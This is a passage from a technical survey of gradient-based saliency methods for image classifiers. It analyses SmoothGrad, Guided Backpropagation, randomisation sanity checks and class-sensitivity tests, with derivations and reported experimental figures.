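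$$N \ge K\left(\frac{G}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

where $G$ is the greatest length that the gradient can have, $d$ is the number of pixels and $K$ is an unspecified constant. Networks with steep gradients need the most copies, while the number of pixels matters little. In their experiments, SmoothGrad and the LIME variant gave nearly the same result with about 100 samples, and SmoothGrad's stability levelled off at about 200. These were tiny networks with 10 units per hidden layer and between 2 and 15 inputs, so the figures may not carry over to photographs.

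Changing $\sigma$ changes the smoothed classifier, so similarity scores at two noise levels are for different pairs of functions. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the smoothed gradient approaches the raw one. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states this limit formally. As $\sigma$ grows, the map depends less on the exact image. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the rate at which the map can change between neighbouring images has an upper bound proportional to $G/\sigma$.

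### Higher derivatives and frequency filters

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argued that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expanded the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original image and averaged the results. The odd-order terms cancel because the noise is symmetric. With many copies, and in more compact notation than theirs, this leaves

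$$\hat{M}_c(x) \approx M_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta M_c(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\Delta^2 M_c(x) + \dots$$

where $\Delta$ adds up the second derivatives with respect to every pixel. They found no term in the series that corresponds to smoothing, and concluded that SmoothGrad adds information from higher derivatives to the raw map.

However, the full series is the Gaussian blur, expanded term by term. Take classifier A at $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.1$. The raw gradient is 11. Adding the second-order term gives −114, and adding the fourth-order term gives 667. Later terms reach about 300,000 in size before they shrink, and the full sum is 1, the same value as in the table. Seo and colleagues' result therefore does not contradict the claim that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. Their result is also of little practical use when the gradient oscillates quickly, because the first few terms add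 up to a value far from the total.

The expansion also needs continuous higher derivatives, which ReLU networks do not have. Each piece of a logit is linear, so at a typical photograph all the logit's higher derivatives are zero, and the series would imply that SmoothGrad leaves the map unchanged. The map actually changes because the noise moves the image across the boundaries between pieces. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that networks are only piecewise smooth, and reply that a network can closely approximate any smooth function. But functions with similar values can have very different gradients, as A and B do.

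Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, offer an account based on frequency. By frequency they mean how rapidly the classifier's output rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, which is different from how fine the detail in a photograph is. Taking the gradient multiplies each ripple by its frequency, which is how A's ripple of height 0.2 becomes a swing of 10. Adding noise shrinks fast ripples far more than slow ones. For signed SmoothGrad, the two steps together multiply a ripple of frequency $\omega$ by

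$$\omega\, e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

This is greatest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$, so SmoothGrad acts as a band-pass filter, which passes a middle range of frequencies and suppresses those on either side. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is most sensitive to ripples of frequency 10, and A's ripple has a frequency of 50.

The frequency account fits the smoothed-classifier identity and helps explain why the choice of $\sigma$ matters so much. Mehrpanah and colleagues showed that maps for a ResNet-50 changed visibly with the noise level, and argued that changing $\sigma$ can make a map contradict itself. In the table above, for example, C's gradient is positive at $\sigma = 0.02$ and negative at $\sigma = 0.05$.

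Their examples and argument concern averages of squared gradients, for which they derive a similar filter. The one-pixel example contradicts this part of the derivation. A's average squared gradient is 51 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and stays at 51 however much noise one adds, because squaring removes the signs that would have let the ripples cancel. The filter account therefore holds for signed SmoothGrad but not for the squared version.

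To address the dependence on $\sigma$, Mehrpanah and colleagues propose averaging squared-gradient maps over many noise levels. Keeping the levels separate would be more informative for comparing classifiers. A and B differ clearly at low noise, and A and C at high noise, so comparing them at several levels would distinguish all three.

### The explanation gap

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, whose authors also include Mehrpanah and Azizpour, proposes a measure of how far an explanation departs from the original model. If $f$ is the classifier's score and $\tilde{f}$ the smoother function that a method explains in its place, the explanation gap is

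$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde{f}) = \int \left\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla\tilde{f}(x)\right\|^2 dx$$

For A at $\sigma = 0.1$ the gap is about 50 per unit of $x$, and for B it is zero.

For many methods nobody can write down $\tilde{f}$, so the paper measures a substitute. It breaks each saliency map into coarse and fine spatial patterns, computes an average frequency weighted by the strength of each pattern, and reports how much this "expected frequency" changes when the method replaces the raw gradient. Here frequency does refer to detail across the width and height of the map. The averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000, were as follows, with the change from the raw map in brackets:

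| Map | Small ReLU network, Imagenette | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Vision transformer, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.221 (0.001) |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 (0.090) | 0.294 (0.031) | 0.222 (0.000) |

Imagenette is a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and a vision transformer is a network design that does not rely on ReLUs. SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by about 27 per cent for the small ReLU network, 6 per cent for the ResNet-50 and less than 1 per cent for the transformer. When the researchers trained the small network with a smoother substitute for the ReLU, its raw map had an expected frequency of only 0.202, and SmoothGrad changed it by 0.005. SmoothGrad can therefore change one network's map a great deal and another's very little.

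The substitute is a weak measure of the gap. Reversing every sign in a map would create a large gap but leave the map's expected frequency unchanged, and moving the highlights from one object to another may barely change that frequency. Using absolute changes also hides their direction. Guided Backpropagation, for example, made the ResNet-50 maps finer-grained than the raw gradient. Signed SmoothGrad needs no substitute because its map is $\nabla\tilde{f}$. The average squared difference between the raw and smoothed maps therefore estimates the gap directly, apart from sampling error.

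Even a perfect measurement of the gap would describe only one classifier at a time. The paper warns that surrogates can give the same explanation for models that behave differently, as happens with A and B, but it did not test whether the maps of different networks converge.

### Classifiers that people smooth on purpose

The smoothed classifier is more than a mathematical device. In randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial attacks, the user runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and averages the outputs. The averaged classifier comes with a mathematical guarantee. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the averaged probabilities of the two most likely classes, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

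$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

can alter the label, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64.

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton examined the gradients of such a classifier. Using a ResNet-50 for ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$ (pixels scaled from 0 to 1), they changed photographs in 300 small steps to raise the average logit of a chosen class. At each step they estimated the gradient by averaging the gradients at 20 noisy copies of the image, which is the SmoothGrad formula. The altered photographs resembled the chosen class, as they do for adversarially trained networks. The same procedure on an ordinary network without smoothing produced images closer to noise.

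In their tests, increasing the number of copies $N$ beyond 20, up to 75, made little visible difference. But raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1 changed the pictures from scattered features of the chosen class to a single coherent object.

The smoothed version of an ordinary network may be more robust than the network itself, so some resemblance between the ordinary network's SmoothGrad map and a robust network's raw map would be justified. But it is a mistake to credit the original network with that robustness when its users run it without noise. The robustness guarantee also applies to averaged probabilities, whereas SmoothGrad usually starts from logits and so explains averaged logits.

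Kaur and colleagues trained the underlying network on noisy images, so their results do not show that averaging alone produces recognisable gradients. Smilkov and colleagues had already noticed that such training makes maps cleaner even without averaging. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such an effect, a theorem linking training on Gaussian noise to an objective that aligns gradients with the structure of the data. A clearer test would apply the same procedure to an ordinary network with and without smoothing. It would also need to check the network's accuracy on the noisy copies, since a network that has never seen such images may misclassify many of them.

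### Differences that remain after smoothing

Zhang and Zhu compared SmoothGrad maps of adversarially trained and ordinary ResNet-18 networks, computing the maps from the logarithm of the class probability. The adversarially trained networks' maps followed outlines, while the ordinary networks' maps were noisier. This difference remained when they altered the images' textures or pushed pixel values towards black or white. The ordinary network's map stayed noisy even for a dog in an almost black-and-white image. They reached the same conclusion from raw gradient maps, so smoothing did not erase the visible difference in their experiments.

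Tests of the networks' behaviour support the distinction. Zhang and Zhu filtered object photographs from the Caltech-256 collection and measured accuracy on those that each network had labelled correctly before filtering. With only coarse patterns left, the ordinary network recognised 15.8 per cent and an adversarially trained one 71.1 per cent. With only fine detail left, the figures were 16.5 and 3.6 per cent. The adversarially trained network depends more on coarse structure than the ordinary one does.

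This may help explain why smoothing could bring the two kinds of map closer together without making them equal. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that fine detail in a picture tends to correspond to rapid changes in the classifier's output as pixel values change, and that noise suppresses these changes most. SmoothGrad may therefore remove more of the ordinary network's evidence than of the robust network's, though no experiment has tested this directly.

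Sampling error is another possible reason for the contrast that Zhang and Zhu saw. Averaging over 100 copies reduces the scatter at each pixel only to a tenth. If an ordinary network's gradient varies much more between copies, its map will keep more random speckle at the same $N$. More averaging could then remove some of the visible noise, even though the difference in behaviour would remain. A second set of maps with fresh noise would separate the two explanations, because speckle from sampling would change between the sets while the smoothed network's structure would stay.

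## A trained network and the same network with random weights

Two trained networks may have similar maps because they depend on the same pixels, but this cannot explain why a trained network's maps would resemble those of a network with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods on networks with random weights and on networks trained with shuffled labels. Their best-known result is that Guided Backpropagation produces almost the same map whether or not the network is trained. SmoothGrad did much better on these tests, although later measurements suggest that it can also make a trained and an untrained network look slightly more alike.

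### Random weights, block by block

The main experiment used Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier. Adebayo and colleagues replaced its weights with random numbers one block at a time, from the class scores back towards the pixels, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. After 17 steps they had replaced everything the network learned in training, including the settings of its normalisation layers. In another version they randomised a single layer at a time and left the rest as trained. They ran the same tests on small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

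Randomising the weights changed the raw gradient maps. The Guided Backpropagation maps showed "no change regardless of model degradation" for every network and image collection, and randomising single layers made almost no difference to them either. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map (a type of class activation map), failed the test in the same way, but Grad-CAM on its own passed.

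Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input maps of a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, still showed the bird's outline after many blocks had lost their trained weights. SSIM, HOG correlation and the rank correlation of absolute values all reflected this. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random, which means the pattern of pixels that raised or lowered the score was no longer related to the original.

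*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) traced the surviving outline to the multiplication by pixel values. The team computed Integrated Gradients for an Inception network with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step of randomisation onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half as high as with it. This supports the suspicion that the shared photograph inflated the scores in Bansal and colleagues' supplementary comparison.

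SSIM could also mislead in the other direction. For Inception v3, the Grad-CAM maps scored as high on SSIM as the maps from the two guided methods, even though Adebayo and colleagues judged Grad-CAM to be sensitive to the weights. A high score after randomisation is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that a method ignores the network.

### Shuffled labels

The label test used the small networks, again on digits and clothing. A network that has memorised shuffled labels has adapted to the images, unlike one with random weights.

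The result for Guided Backpropagation was less clear. Its maps changed visibly, but they still showed most of the digit as positive evidence, and a reader could easily have found them plausible. Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input maps also changed, especially in sign, but kept the shape of the digit. This is almost inevitable on MNIST because the background pixels are zero, so any map multiplied by the pixel values is also zero outside the digit.

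### A radiograph and an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also tried Guided Backpropagation on an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages in months from bone X-rays. They compared the trained network's map with one made after replacing all its weights with random ones, and called the two "virtually indistinguishable". The comparison covers a single radiograph and has no similarity score, but it illustrates the practical danger. Someone who took the bright bone contours as the network's reasons for its estimate would have found the same reasons in a network that could not estimate age.

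An edge detector marks the places in a picture where brightness changes sharply, and it needs no network to do so. On three ImageNet photographs, its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. When Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps, the Guided Backpropagation maps looked much the same as before. Since edges also outline the object, a viewer who already knows what the picture shows may accept them as an explanation of the label.

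An untrained convolutional layer can produce edges in a saliency map because it applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one such layer, whose score is the sum of all the ReLU outputs. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform region they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but near an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it.

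For example, take a single row of pixels that are dark (0.2) on the left and bright (1) on the right. Let each unit compute three times its own pixel minus the two neighbouring pixels. The unit at the last dark pixel receives $3(0.2) - 0.2 - 1 = -0.6$ and is off, while all the others are on. A pixel's gradient is 3 if its own unit is on, minus 1 for each neighbouring unit that is on. Across the step, the gradient map reads

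$$1,\quad 1,\quad 2,\quad -2,\quad 2,\quad 1,\quad 1$$

The edge is obvious even though the weights 3 and −1 are arbitrary. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. Nie and colleagues propose a more specific theory for Guided Backpropagation, in which the method partly reconstructs the input image.

### The objection from the choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of the weight test depends on the task as well as on the saliency method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so if a random network happens to respond to the digit, its map will highlight the same thing as a correct map of the trained network. ImageNet photographs, which often have one object in the centre, may cause the same problem.

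Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which they knew where the evidence was and an untrained network had no reason to prefer it:

- They erased the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the missing half. On intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from that of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another learned to name the digit, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Each network's map highlighted the object that it had to identify.
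- They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with the label always coming from a fixed group of five categories. A ResNet-18 reached about 77 per cent accuracy. Its map highlighted only the picture that determined the label, whereas the maps of a random network and of the same network before this extra training highlighted both.

Raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally well in the comparisons with several objects, so Yona and Greenfeld think the test itself gives no reason to prefer the raw gradient. They do not dispute that a method for debugging models must depend on the model. They presented the results as example images without similarity scores. This matters less here than it would for subtler differences, because the objects are in different places.

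The digit-and-shape experiment is especially relevant to comparisons between models because it used two successful networks that performed different tasks on the same image. Guided Backpropagation produced different maps for the two networks, which rules out the strongest interpretation of the original result, that the method never responds to what a network has learned.

This does not make Guided Backpropagation safe on ordinary photographs, however. A user comparing two dog classifiers has one task and one dog in the picture, so they cannot rely on the method's success with espressos and baboons. Even if the task explains why a trained and a random network have the same map, the map still cannot distinguish them on that task. The custom tasks show that the method can separate networks that rely on different objects. Yona and Greenfeld did not test the much harder case in which one network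 relies on an object's texture and the other on its shape.

### What randomising from the top leaves behind

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two kinds of test that gave conflicting results. Using three other ImageNet networks and 1,000 photographs, they confirmed that Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradient methods under weight randomisation. But when they blurred the 30 regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the raw gradient, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients.

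One reason for the conflict is that the weight test rewards noise. SSIM depends on the covariance between two maps, so any map whose pixels fluctuate independently will have a low score. Binder and colleagues showed that, if the covariance cannot be negative, the smallest expected absolute SSIM is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

With $C_2 = 0.0036$ and a variance of 0.05 in each patch, this is about 0.03. A method that outputs random static would therefore pass the weight test almost perfectly, even though its maps explain nothing. Raw gradients of ReLU networks look rather like static, which gives them an advantage over Guided Backpropagation on this test.

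Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the upper layers preserves much of the network's activity. The lower layers still detect the same features, and strong activations tend to dominate the layers above, even through random weights. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit above is positive, the weak group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of matching or exceeding it. An accurate map should therefore still highlight the regions with strong activations, and features that the lower layers do not respond to, such as the plain surface of a lake, should remain unimportant.

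ResNets have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were strongly correlated with the original ones. The network had changed little, so an accurate saliency map should have changed little too.

These arguments are convincing for networks that are only partly random, and they make it unwise to rank methods by how quickly their maps change. They are a weaker defense of Guided Backpropagation at the end of the procedure, when no trained features remain in the lower layers. The bone-age network's weights were completely random, and its map still looked the same.

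The blurring test is not decisive either. Blurring removes fine detail, and a map that follows edges will highlight regions with plenty of detail to remove, so it could score well for many different networks without showing how they differ. Scoring an edge detector on the same test would help show whether Guided Backpropagation's advantage comes from the network or from the picture. Binder and colleagues accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanation. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomisation has any effect.

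### SmoothGrad and the random network

Unlike Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad did not fail either test. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps, like the raw gradients, changed substantially when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Their summary does not list SmoothGrad by name as passing or failing the random-weights test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) interprets their junco figure as a pass, but notes that the map ends up as a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad was sensitive to random weights after they removed the multiplication by pixel values.

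The row of pixels above shows how smoothing can preserve an edge without any training. With a noise level of 0.1 and many copies, SmoothGrad gives values of about 0.7 in the dark region and 1.0 in the bright one. At the step, it gives 1.4, −1.6 and 2.0. The noise softens the pattern of active units but does not remove it. In a deep network, the raw gradient may contain a faint pattern of this kind under a lot of static, and averaging would reduce the static more than the pattern.

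Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) unintentionally tested this idea in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They wanted to remove the advantage that noisy methods have in the weight test. Their revised version, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), averages each network's maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained layers remain below random ones. When the method under test is the raw gradient, the averaging turns it into SmoothGrad. The experiment therefore measures how SmoothGrad affects the resemblance between a trained network's maps and those of its randomised counterpart.

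Hedström and colleagues found that, for a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, averaging over 50 copies strongly raised the SSIM between the trained and randomised networks' maps for gradient methods, but hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. Most of the change came within the first 50 copies, after which the curves flattened. Bansal and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared an ordinary network with a robust one. Because the pattern also appears when one network's weights are randomised, it is not evidence that two networks have learned similar things. However, Hedström and colleagues measured the effect of the number of copies across all stages of randomisation, including stages at which the network was still partly trained.

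However, removing noise did not overturn the original ranking. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for the VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for the ResNet-18. Noise seems to explain only a small part of the differences between methods.

Their other revision, Efficient MPRT, avoids similarity scores. It sorts the values in a map into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase after complete randomisation:

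$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat{e}$ is the random network's. No method was best across the four combinations of network and image collection. This entropy-based score is of little use for comparing two models, because a histogram does not record where the values are. Shuffling a map's pixels would leave its entropy unchanged.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reran the weight test on a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and reported the similarity at full randomisation. The averages below cover 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet categories. Each cell gives the rank correlation of absolute values, then the HOG correlation.

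| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.013 / 0.009 | 0.148 / 0.134 | −0.003 / 0.041 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.084 / 0.101 | 0.233 / 0.214 | 0.010 / 0.038 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.207 / 0.348 | 0.277 / 0.424 | 0.272 / 0.362 |

The rerun did not include Guided Backpropagation. It also left out SSIM, on the grounds that structure from the image can keep such scores misleadingly high.

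SmoothGrad's scores are low. Even at the highest rank correlation, 0.233, the two maps share only about 5 per cent of the variance in their pixel rankings, so SmoothGrad is not simply detecting edges, as Guided Backpropagation may be. But its scores are higher than the raw gradient's for both convolutional networks, and about 1.6 times as high for the ResNet-50. Bansal and colleagues presented an increase of up to 1.4 times as a sign that de-noising misleads, but that is no larger than the increase found here with a random network. The two studies' scores are different, and Bansal and colleagues smoothed only one of the two maps, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. They still show that a ratio means little without a random network as a control.

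The ResNet-50 figures call for some caution because the 2026 test kept the trained values in the normalisation layers, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had randomised those too. The randomised ResNet-50 was also odd, because hiding whole patches of the image no longer changed its output. Smoothing made almost no difference for the vision transformer. This fits the idea that convolutional layers supply the leftover edges, but the transformer differs from the other two networks in many ways.

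### From a random network to a second trained one

For two trained networks of the same design, a strong enough resemblance to a random network forces them to resemble each other. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the correlations of their maps with the map of one random network. The correlation $r_{12}$ between the two trained networks' maps then satisfies

$$r_{12} \ge r_1r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

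If both correlations are 0.95, the trained networks' maps must correlate at 0.8 or more, whatever the networks have learned. If both are 0.233, as for SmoothGrad on the ResNet-50, the lower limit is −0.89, which is barely a constraint.

When Guided Backpropagation maps barely change after a network's weights are randomised, a close match between two classifiers' maps does not show whether they use the same features, because the maps would have matched anyway. A clear difference between the maps is more useful, because two networks of the same design can differ only through their weights. The networks that named digits and shapes are an example.

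A saliency method can pass the weight test and still fail to distinguish one trained network from another. Suppose a method outlines the main object for any network with better than 50 per cent accuracy and returns static for the rest. It would pass, because a random network would get static, but it would give the same map of an image for every network above 50 per cent.

Two networks can also produce similar maps through very different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* treats a saliency map's calculation as a set of weighted routes from the class score back to the pixels, and measures how far the routes of two networks overlap. After randomisation, the overlap was about as small as between two independent random networks, even where the maps kept some of their structure. The measure would be hard to use on two separately trained models because it identifies each unit by its position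 in the network. Reordering the units leaves every output unchanged but could make the routes appear unrelated.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment lacked a control network with random weights, but the weight test suggests how one would score. If Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same map for a ResNet-50 with random weights as for the ordinary network, the random network should score close to the ordinary network's 0.377. SmoothGrad's result is harder to predict. Its maps of trained and random networks differ a great deal, so a random ResNet-50 could score well below the trained one. The gap between the two scores would indicate how much of the similarity depends on training.

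## Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Guided Backpropagation responds so little to a network's weights because it partly reconstructs the input image. Nie and colleagues proved that, for a simple network with random weights and enough filters, the map approaches the input image whichever class the user asks about. The raw gradient of the same network is noise.

### The average over random filters

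The network in the proof has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. The convolutional layer applies $F$ small sets of weights, called filters, to every patch of the image. Let $w_i$ be filter $i$, $u_j$ the pixel values in patch $j$, and $v_{ij}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at patch $j$ to the score for class $c$. Then

$$S_c(x) = \sum_j \sum_i v_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot u_j)$$

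All the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$.

A unit is on when $w_i \cdot u_j$ is positive. For the pixels of patch $j$, the raw gradient adds up the filters of all units that are on, each multiplied by its output weight. The signal that reaches each ReLU from above is simply $v_{ij}$, so Guided Backpropagation also drops every unit with a negative output weight:

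$$\text{raw: } \sum_i v_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot u_j > 0]\,w_i \qquad \text{guided: } \sum_i \max(v_{ij}, 0)\,\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot u_j > 0]\,w_i$$

With many filters, each sum is close to $F$ times its average term. The output weights are independent of the filters, so this average is the product of two simpler averages.

The average output weight is zero for the raw gradient, because positive and negative values are equally likely. Setting the negative values to zero raises the average to $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$.

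The other average is over the filters. A filter switches its unit on only if it points to the same side as the patch. Its components at right angles to the patch are positive as often as negative, so they cancel. The component along the patch is always positive when the unit is on, so it survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot u_j > 0]\,w_i\right] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{u_j}{\|u_j\|}$$

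The older deconvolutional network helps show that both averages matter. It drops negative signals but doesn't account for whether a unit was on, so it averages over all the filters and gets zero.

| Method | Average output weight | Average filter | Average term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0 | Along the patch | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | Positive | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Positive | Along the patch | $\frac{s^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{u_j}{\lVert u_j \rVert}$ |

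Where the average is zero, only random scatter remains, which Nie and colleagues show is approximately Gaussian noise. Guided Backpropagation's last step is to put the patches back in place and add them where they overlap. The total does not depend on the class $c$, and if every patch has the same length $\|u_j\|$, it is a multiple of $x$.

Patches of a real photograph differ in length. Dividing by $\|u_j\|$ strengthens the faint ones, so the calculation predicts a copy of the image with its local contrast evened out.

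An average over only a few filters is noisy. Nie and colleagues estimate that the number of filters needed grows roughly as $q/\varepsilon^2$, where $q$ is the number of values in a filter and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error in the average filter. For 3-by-3 filters on a colour image, $q$ is 27, and getting the error below 0.1 takes at most about a thousand filters.

In a single patch, the ratio of the copy's strength to the noise is about $\sqrt{F/q}/\pi$. Nie and colleagues tested a random network with 256 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which gives a ratio of 0.42. But each pixel belongs to about 12 overlapping patches, and averaging over them raises the ratio to about 1.5. The map was a recognisable picture of a tabby cat. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole image as input, so $q$ is about 150,000 and there are no overlapping patches to average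 over. With 4,096 hidden units, the ratio is only 0.05, and the map was noise.

The proof extends to deeper random networks, because the signal that reaches the first layer from later layers still behaves like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero. In a random VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. Results were similar for a ResNet-50, the design that Bansal and colleagues used, except for a grid-like texture that Nie and colleagues tentatively attribute to the skip connections.

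### What training changes

Trained filters do not point evenly in all directions, so some image patches activate none of them and disappear from the map. First-layer filters in trained networks typically detect edges, so patches without edges are likely to disappear first, and later layers remove more. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the trained network's map as a partial recovery of the image. The map differs slightly from an edge detector's output because it leaves out some of the background that the detector keeps.

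To find out which layers do this, they loaded trained weights into a VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. The map lost more of the picture as they added trained convolutional layers, up to the fifth and last block. Adding the trained fully connected layers, which turn the convolutional features into class scores, made almost no visible difference. They also randomised one layer at a time in the trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the map, and randomising one in the third block restored much of the background. Randomising a layer in the fifth block left the map clean, with no background.

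These results qualify the finding that Guided Backpropagation does not depend on a network's weights. Its maps for two trained classifiers can differ if their convolutional layers keep different parts of the picture. If those layers keep the same parts, the maps can look alike even when the upper layers use those parts to produce different classifications.

Nie and colleagues also tried to explain why the class makes so little difference in a trained network. They found that the weights leading into two units of the first fully connected layer had nearly identical histograms, and inferred that the modified gradients from any two such units would give nearly the same map. Guided Backpropagation combines these maps with positive weights, so the result would also be nearly the same for every class. This inference is weaker than the theorem, because two sets of weights can have the same histogram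 and still attach their largest values to different features. The evidence for trained networks is therefore mainly experimental.

### Maps for different classes

Nie and colleagues computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat using a trained VGG-16. The Guided Backpropagation maps were almost the same whether they chose the highest-scoring class or a random one, while the raw gradient maps changed greatly. They also took 10,000 ImageNet images, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the Euclidean distance between the maps for the two classes. The average distance was much larger for the raw gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, in both trained and random networks. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The raw gradient map changed substantially, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly did.

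*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) repeated the distance test on a VGG-19 with 1,000 images and included SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's maps for two classes were much farther apart than Guided Backpropagation's, so SmoothGrad has this weakness to a lesser degree. However, the distance test, like the weight test, makes noisy methods look better than they are. In a picture with a dog and a cat, SmoothGrad's map for "cat" highlighted both animals.

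In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) measured the correlation between a network's saliency maps for its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring classes. They argue that this correlation should be near zero because the lowest-scoring class is almost certainly absent from the picture. For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation on 1,000 ImageNet photographs was close to 1 at every layer of a VGG-16 that they examined.

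Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, used the same comparison to find the cause. They tested three methods that pass on only positive signals, and then changed each one to let negative signals through. Besides Guided Backpropagation, they used RectGrad, which keeps a signal only if its product with the unit's activation exceeds a threshold, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which shares out the class score among the units of each lower layer in turn. The figures are rank correlations between the outlines in the two maps, averaged over a collection of photographs called PASCAL VOC:

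| Method | Positive signals only | Negative signals restored |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.99 | 0.44 (the raw gradient) |
| RectGrad | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| LRP | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Khakzar and colleagues also checked whether the brightest point of a map lay on the right object in pictures with several objects. With Guided Backpropagation, it did 48.7 per cent of the time. When they reused the map for the highest-scoring class for every object in the picture, that figure fell only to 47.5 per cent, while the raw gradient's fell from 52.7 to 45.1 per cent. They note that the raw gradient's maps also looked insensitive to the class on many images.

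Guided Backpropagation maps retain some information about the class. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Gu and Tresp found that, for photographs with several labelled objects, a VGG-16's maps for different classes had zeros in almost the same places. Before any rescaling, the average values of two such maps differed by up to 80 per cent of the larger average. Researchers usually rescale each map before displaying or comparing it, as Bansal and colleagues did, which hides this difference. Gu and Tresp recovered some class information by subtracting one rescaled map from another, so the patterns must also differ slightly.

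Class tests also compare models, because two class scores from one network amount to two classifiers that share every layer except the last. If Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for the highest- and lowest-scoring labels, it would also give nearly the same map for two classifiers that process the picture identically up to the last layer and then reach opposite conclusions.

This suggests a simple control for comparing separate networks with Guided Backpropagation. The control compares the first network's map for the correct class with the second network's map for its lowest-scoring class. If these maps are as similar as the two networks' maps for the correct class, the similarity between the correct-class maps is not evidence that the networks base the label on the same image features.

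### Two classifiers with opposite gradients

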